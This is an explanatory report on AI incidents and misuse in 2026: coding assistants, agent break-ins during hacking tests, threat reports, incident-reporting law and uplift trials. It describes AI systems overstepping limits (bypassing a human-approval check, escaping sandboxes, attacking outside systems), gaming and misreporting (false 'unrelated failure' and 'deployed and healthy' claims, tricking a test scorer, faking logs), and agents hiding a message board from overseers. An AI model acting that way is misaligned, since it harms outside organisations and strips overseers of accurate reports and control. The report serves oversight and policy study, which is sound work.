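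The assistants finished 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated to their work or had existed before. They ran the test on the original code to check this in only 23 cases. After a failed stage, they overlooked the earlier error 95% of the time.

Tests that other people write are stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38% of its tasks. Reviewers examined some of its solutions by hand and judged that all of them needed further changes before they could be added to the project. Today's models are much better, but Ma and colleagues' experiment shows that a score near 222 out of 222 is still possible when a library is missing.

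### What can be put right, and what cannot

Much of this harm is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Developers keep their code in version-control software such as Git, which stores every saved version, so they can return to an earlier one and use the log to find what the assistant changed. Tang and colleagues judged that wasted effort and lost trust were the only harms to developers in 90.5% of the episodes they studied. Another 8.4% damaged the code or the wider system in ways that were easy to reverse.

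Providers could also check each report with a detector like the one Yang and colleagues built before the user sees it, and return any unsupported claims to the assistant to correct. Training a model against the detector's verdicts is riskier. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may learn to write false claims that the detector misses.

Eleven episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the assistant rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, it published a release without asking. The study covered 20,574 sessions, so there was about one such episode per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a day would have roughly 500 a day. The estimate is rough, because the language model that graded the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time and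 could grade only what developers complained about.

Nine of the eleven affected the project as a whole or something outside it, such as a published release. Version control cannot undo changes to other people's systems, including those that AI agents have broken into. It also doesn't usually store the records that a program collects while running. In July 2025, an AI coding tool from Replit "wiped out a software company's database", according to a Fortune headline that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites. A company can recover from such a deletion only if it has a backup that the assistant could not also delete.

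Problems in code are harder to correct after it reaches production, the live system that customers use, than while it awaits review. In one session that Transluce examined, a coding assistant switched off a project's requirement that a person approve each change, added its own change to the main code and switched the requirement back on. The project's software then automatically installed the change on a live test system. The developer had seen only a message that the checks had passed and that the assistant was merging. Because the log recorded every step, anyone who read it could have reversed the change within minutes. But on a system with customers, restoring the old code would not refund a wrong payment or retrieve leaked personal data.

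A false report can prolong such damage by giving the developer a reason to stop looking. In Yang and colleagues' study, an assistant uploaded a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the old, faulty version, which was still running. The new version had not started.

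## How break-ins by AI agents were discovered in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had got into the systems of outside organisations. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the provider holds the log, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved. By contrast, a developer who doubts a coding assistant's report can check the log.

Most of these break-ins began in tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, the agent is told to retrieve a piece of text hidden on a practice machine. Providers run these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no open route to the internet. They also switch off the safeguards that public versions have, to see what the model can do without them.

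### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and copied private code and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked out how to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents attacked mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored the test.

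Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, stopped the intruder, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff investigating it found login details for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

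OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the hacking test and the agents' message board, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to a takeover of the internal software store through which the agents passed their messages. They took the store offline, closed the holes they had found and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. A day after the tests resumed, the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

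OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It learned of the break-in nine days after it began, which is fairly quick, but about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. Both the software and the staff had detected signs of a problem, but the warnings did not reach people with the authority to stop the tests.

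### The Australian Medicare portal

The internal OpenAI agent behind the Medicare break-in was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, and it lacked the safeguards of the public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

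OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and test runs. On 10 September, four weeks later, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The government, not OpenAI, then told the public, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) on 24 September.

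Of the 97 days between the break-in and that report, finding the break-in took up to 54, OpenAI's decision to write took 29, and the Australian side took 14. OpenAI has since apologised. It said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

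### What Anthropic and Google found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

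In all three cases Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines, built by an outside testing company called Irregular, were online. In one test the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. The library's security software removed the package automatically, but Anthropic did not learn of it until it did its own search.

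That search missed a break-in from January. It had relied on an AI agent to look through the records and skipped a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic's staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are full records of what a model wrote and did. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that the scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

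In October, Anthropic disclosed episodes in which Claude had used public websites in ways nobody intended. On 18 July, during a test on randomly chosen websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up an eyewitness account of a real unsolved killing and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. The police system's notification email went to spam, and Anthropic came across the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another model that could not load a practice form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site in May and August.

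Google's case has the fewest known dates. In May, Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed this on 18 September and said that the model had stopped once it worked out that the companies were real. Google also said that the companies knew, but did not say when they had found out. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. If they are counting from the day Google learned of the break-ins, it learned in late July, around the time of OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements.

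The table counts each delay from the event itself.

| Case | Event | Who noticed first | Provider knew after | Provider told victim after | Public knew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, searching old runs | Up to 54 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Not stated | Perhaps 2 months | Not stated | About 4 months |
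| Anthropic, earliest of the July disclosures | April | Anthropic, searching old runs | About 3 months | About 3 months | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, January break-in | January | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | About 7 months | Within 8 months | About 8 months |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in test logs | 72 days | About 11 weeks | About 12 weeks |

This count is incomplete. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a case from its own testing. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

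### What the outside investigators could and could not see

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The access was unusually good, and Wijk and colleagues call it an excellent precedent.

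But OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded the earlier episodes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's own investigation. The outside team did not examine why the tests continued after the sighting in May and the alert in June, so that part of the history relies on OpenAI's account. The team could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

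The records were not wholly reliable. Agents had experimented with faking entries in their own logs, and at least 96 of the transcripts contained faked commands. These were all small, obvious trials, but a skilful fake would be harder to spot. The three people reviewing the records had far too much to read, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

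METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. A second opinion is useful because Anthropic has already changed its view. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September its staff had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with some clues altered, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

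### Complete logs that nobody had searched

The provider had a detailed log of most of these events from the start. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed a break-in itself, and the others depended on a provider that had no particular reason to look. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic's account supports him, since the company began searching only after a competitor's announcement.

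There are too many transcripts for people to read, so software has to do it. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan picked out would take one person about 77 working years. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the break-ins it already knew about. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the booby-trapped package, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

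Monitoring that began at public release would have missed these cases. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Other models in the table were on sale, but the harm came from the provider's own tests. Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that its public safeguards would have added protection. That is plausible, so the cases are weak evidence of how often customers' agents break into systems. But hacking tests are part of premarket assurance, the effort to show that models are safe enough to release, and here they harmed outsiders before release.

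### Why the reporting rules missed most of them

The laws define a reportable incident mainly by grave harm, and few if any of these break-ins caused such harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours but uses nearly the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met that definition, and California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or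 serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an inquiry, although the law may not cover the incident.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, proposes extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, more reliable ways to identify which agent acted, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. Under such rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its responders found on 27 June. With a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have heard by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in,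 but with California's 15-day deadline the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, during the break-in. A regulator might have misjudged the warning as the on-call staff did, but it would have given the warning a second review.

In October, US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers near misses. It counts an agent's serious breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected.

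Wider reporting duties could also make companies less willing to look for incidents. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic found its break-ins, and OpenAI found the one in Australia, by searching old runs that no law required them to search. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report or be sued over. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. These would make searching less risky but would not require it, and neither would a shorter deadline that starts at discovery. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have reduced the time between discovery and OpenAI's email from 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Only a duty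 to search old runs at regular intervals would have shortened that earlier delay.

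## What developers' threat reports show about misuse, and what they miss

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not intend their agents to break into other organisations, but criminals, spies and propagandists use AI to cause harm deliberately and hide their purpose from the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators to find these users and publish some of the results in threat reports, which describe misuse that a provider found and stopped on its own service. Google also publishes threat reports, including one in 2026 on attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on the first model's answers.

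Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes in unusual detail how investigators work. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fake news, dating scams, weapons software and virus research.

### From a first signal to a published case

An investigation often starts with a signal from a classifier, a program that scans requests and answers for signs of a banned use. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how easily the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Staff looked further, partly because a military institute was to do the work, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

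Developers also learn about misuse from outside tips. The September report describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic found seven of them through its own detectors and investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led the company to a Russian producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led it to someone writing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50.

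Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. Shared servers, reused instructions and similar working habits can connect accounts that look unrelated. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Some operators also reveal who they are. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but told Claude their employers and job roles.

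Intent is harder to establish, especially in biology, where the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic banned a researcher who was redesigning toxins under a state programme and had told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. It formally based the ban on the researcher's use of Claude from a region where the company doesn't offer it.

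After a ban, the company builds new detectors based on the operation's behavior and passes details to other firms and to governments. When it found a network of more than 20 fraudulent dating apps, it alerted Apple and Google, which run the app stores, and the other AI developers whose models the apps used. Finally, it decides which cases to publish.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The first case study in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic stopped the operation in July, according to The Hacker News (2025), and The Japan Times (2025) reported that the attacks all took place within about a month. That is fast for an investigation, but at least 17 organisations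 had already been attacked.

Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025 and published the details two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). AI agents carried out much of the attack themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

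OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, announced bans on two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed their articles with small and medium-sized news outlets. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes one of these journalists, a supposed American freelancer whose Instagram account was based in Iran, according to Instagram's data. The articles appeared over 15 months, but this doesn't show that the group used ChatGPT throughout.

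The Russian group ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by its staff. OpenAI learned about most of this operation only because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT. Those reports also linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence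 campaigns* (2026). But the operators had reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

| Operation | Source | Known running time | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | Anthropic, August 2025 | About a month | At least 17 victims, with demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI, October 2026 | 15 months | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
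| Russian front centre | OpenAI, October 2026 | Since May 2026 or earlier | False stories in the news, some of which drew official denials |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least four months | 8,913 articles with few real readers |
| Attacks on European political parties and media by one activist | Anthropic, September 2026 | About a month | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
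| Dating apps with AI characters posing as people | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people deceived |

Investigators rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform. Anthropic rated eight of its nine operations, placing one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. It learned of the Category Four operation, the radio station in the Central African Republic, from an outside tip. OpenAI put the Russian front centre in Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted.

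An influence campaign can reach many people without persuading them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

### Where investigators cannot see

A provider sees only its own service. Anthropic can watch an influence operation while its operators plan it, but has to rely on other platforms and outside researchers once the material is public. It doesn't see everything on its own service either. The virus researchers' platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of the conversations. The activist who attacked European parties used keys stolen from paying customers, so his requests were mixed in with theirs. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home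 doesn't appear in any provider's logs.

Operators also split their work among several tools. In two weeks the dating network sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude, while another company's model suggested replies for the network's human workers and a third model made the pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The virus researchers' platform automatically sent a competitor's model any request that Claude was likely to refuse. Each provider then has only some of the evidence, and what it has may be harmless.

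Many requests look ordinary on their own. The instructions for the dating characters read like those of any companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A Russian buying equipment for defence customers asked Claude for price enquiries and supplier lists. An Iranian building spying software had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by breaking the work into small web-development tasks. Even undisguised requests can succeed. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance tasks.

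The reports don't give the number of cases that investigators missed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. If that figure doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The closest it comes to a full count is a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But that search could only count users the company had already connected to such an institution.

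It is also rarely clear what a ban achieved. The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to collect Claude's answers, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set of accounts. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on the service's own machines with local models, so the ban stopped further development with Claude but left the system running.

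It is also hard to tell whether refusals prevent harm. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. To know whether a ban or refusal prevented harm, investigators would have to know what the operators did next, usually on someone else's service.

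### Estimating the misuse that nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

The same method could estimate hidden misuse. Suppose that in one year a provider finds 60 operations on its service, that journalists, researchers and police find 40 on the same service, and that 12 are on both lists. The provider found 12 of the outsiders' 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all operations too, its 60 imply a total of

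60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

Together the two sides found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different operations, so both missed 112 of the estimated 200. With numbers this small, the overlap could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance, which would give estimated totals of about 267 or 160.

The calculation works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an operation no more or less likely to be on the other. Shared leads break this assumption. Suppose the provider found six of the 12 only because the outsiders told it about them. Without those six, the provider's list falls to 54 and the overlap to six, so the estimated total is 360, with 272 unseen. The original estimate was too low because the tips made the provider seem better at finding operations than it was.

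Outsiders can also get leads from the provider. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the 2025 extortion case lists Anthropic's own report among its sources. If the outside list drew on that database, counting the case as an independent find would make the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

Some operations are also easier for everyone to find. If 200 are careless enough for either side to catch and another 300 leave no detectable trace, the method will still give an estimate of about 200, though the total is 500.

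Early bans push the estimate up instead. Suppose the provider stopped 20 of its 60 operations before they did anything in public. Outsiders could not have found those, so the comparison should use only the other 40. That gives 40 × 40 / 12, or about 133 operations that went public. Adding back the 20 stopped early brings the total down to about 153, although this leaves out any operations that the provider missed and that failed before going public.

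Matching the lists is also hard because outsiders seldom know which model an operation used, and different investigators give the same group different names. For example, the group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 appears to be the one other researchers call Midnight Blizzard. Every missed match makes the overlap look smaller than it is, so the estimate comes out too large.

A provider could make a real estimate of the total number of operations possible without publishing any case in full. It would have to use a fixed definition to record every operation it confirmed in a given year, along with the date the activity began, the date of the ban and the source of the first lead. Outsiders would keep the same records and note which of their leads came from the provider. A trusted body, such as a government AI institute, could compare the lists in confidence and publish only the totals, the overlap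 and the number of shared leads. A list from a second provider would help to test whether the first two lists were independent. Anthropic already states how it found each of the nine influence operations it has published, but it chose which ones to publish.

### What providers withhold, and why

Providers have good reason not to explain in detail how they catch people, because attackers study defences. The GTG-20006 group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. A company trying to copy Claude's reasoning tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and research techniques in its biological cases. It also told Apple and Google which publisher identities the dating apps used in their stores, but left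 those out of the public report. The need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding totals, because an attacker would gain nothing useful from knowing that a provider found, say, 60 operations last year, six of them after tips from outsiders.

Published cases also help defenders, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for publishing them. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a Russian campaign to promote a supposed Israeli expert body. About a week later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* added that the body's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the body.

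### Threat reports as evidence of safety

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and that a provider can sometimes find it, but their counts are minimums. They can also show a safeguard working in a particular case. For example, one researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the uplift, the extra ability the researcher gained from the model, was mostly clerical.

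The absence of cases is much weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of its September cases involved the Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months covered. Some misuse also appears to have moved to other models. Employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

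A falling number of cases is just as ambiguous. Suppose the provider in the worked example finds 30 operations the next year instead of 60. If outsiders still find 40 and the overlap drops to six, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 6 = 200, so there is as much misuse as before and the provider is catching half as much of it. If outsiders find only 20 and the overlap is still six, the estimate is 100, so misuse has halved. A threat report that gave only the provider's count would show 30 in both cases.

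## Misuse that leaves no sign that AI helped

Investigators can compare lists of AI-assisted operations, but the lists include only cases in which somebody recognised that AI was involved, so they will miss many crimes. Suppose a pensioner sends money to a fraudster after reading a fluent, well-researched letter that seems to come from her bank. She has the letter, and the police may find the account that received the money. Neither shows whether the fraudster wrote the letter with a chatbot, copied it from a forum or paid somebody to write it, and the fraudster has no reason to tell them.

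Uplift is harder to observe than the use of AI, because it is the difference between what a person achieves with a model and what they would have achieved with other tools, and only one of those outcomes happens. Even if the police recover every message a fraudster sent to a chatbot, they learn only what the model contributed to his letter. He might have done just as well with a template from the internet, in which case the uplift was close to zero, or he might have given up. Uplift can also be negative, if the model gives an offender bad advice.

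### How the use of AI comes to light

Misuse of AI usually comes to light when the police find chat records after a crime or the provider's own systems flag a conversation. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) describes the growing use of such records in US courts. These records over-represent careless offenders, because the police need a suspect before they can search a phone, and the suspect must have typed the plan into a service that kept it.

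On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the broadcaster DW. OpenAI's misuse detection had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the activity fell below the company's threshold for doing so, and banned the account. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

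OpenAI had detected the shooter's misuse eight months before the killings, but nobody outside the company learned of it. The ban did not keep her off the service, since OpenAI later found a second account, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* (2026). In September, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that a Mother Jones investigation had found she discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, and wrote that the chatbot gave her specific advice. Even these records cannot establish uplift, because other people have carried out school shootings without a chatbot and nobody can know what she would have done without one.

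Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would now refer such an account to the police. A case in Florida that spring led to an arrest rather than an attack. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he meant to kill his former girlfriend. Automatic checks flagged the chats, OpenAI's reviewers read them and the company reported him to the FBI, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case. The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff, whose detectives compared them with texts he had sent her and arrested him about six days later, on 29 May. He pleaded guilty and the court gave him eight years' probation, according to the Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said that he had never owned a gun.

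The Florida chats are evidence of what the man intended, but they provide little evidence of whether the model made him more capable. No one can tell whether he would have attacked her. A lower threshold for referral will catch more people like him, along with many who would never have harmed anyone. If one ChatGPT user in a million wrote something alarming each week, reviewers would have 800 cases a week to judge from 800 million weekly users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already cannot keep up.

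### What open weights take away

OpenAI's staff learned of both cases because the conversations ran on OpenAI's machines. An offender who runs an open-weight model at home has no account to ban and leaves no logs with a provider. The police can therefore recover only what the offender's own computer has kept, and they will look there only once they have a suspect. The developer also cannot recall the model if it turns out to give dangerous help.

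Incident reporting laws mostly place duties on the developer, which in these cases doesn't know about the misuse. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) make this objection to New York's RAISE Act, which decides whom to regulate by how much money and computing power went into training a model. They argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, and that the law should consider how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

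Matias and Zhang's proposal would probably help most with companies that build products on open models, because these companies have customers, records and something to lose. It would do much less about one person with a downloaded model, who is the least likely to report anything. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, but a criminal would have reason to stay silent however easy it was.

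### Measuring uplift before anyone is harmed

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, a comparison that a crime doesn't provide. The organisers recruit volunteers and randomly give some of them a model, while the others use ordinary resources, usually the internet. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in success is probably due to the model. The tasks are harmless substitutes for the steps of an attack, so the organisers can measure uplift without waiting for someone to be harmed.

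*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI assistance in biology. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. The AI group could use the best models from three companies, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

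So few people finished that the main comparison is nearly uninformative. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to finish. At the success rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely for those models and those people, but it is compatible with no help and with a doubling. The AI group did get further into the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

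This result differs sharply from results on written tests. According to a METR post by one of the trial's organisers (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some participants alternated between the two conditions, so the comparison was not purely randomised.

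Trials with experts are very small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its pre-release tests, reports a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan. Twelve had the model and six had only the internet. The group with the model wrote significantly better plans, but nobody produced a complete one.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The researchers gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Safeguards probably reduced the AI's effect, since half of the people using it had requests refused.

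| Trial | People | Comparison group | Result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
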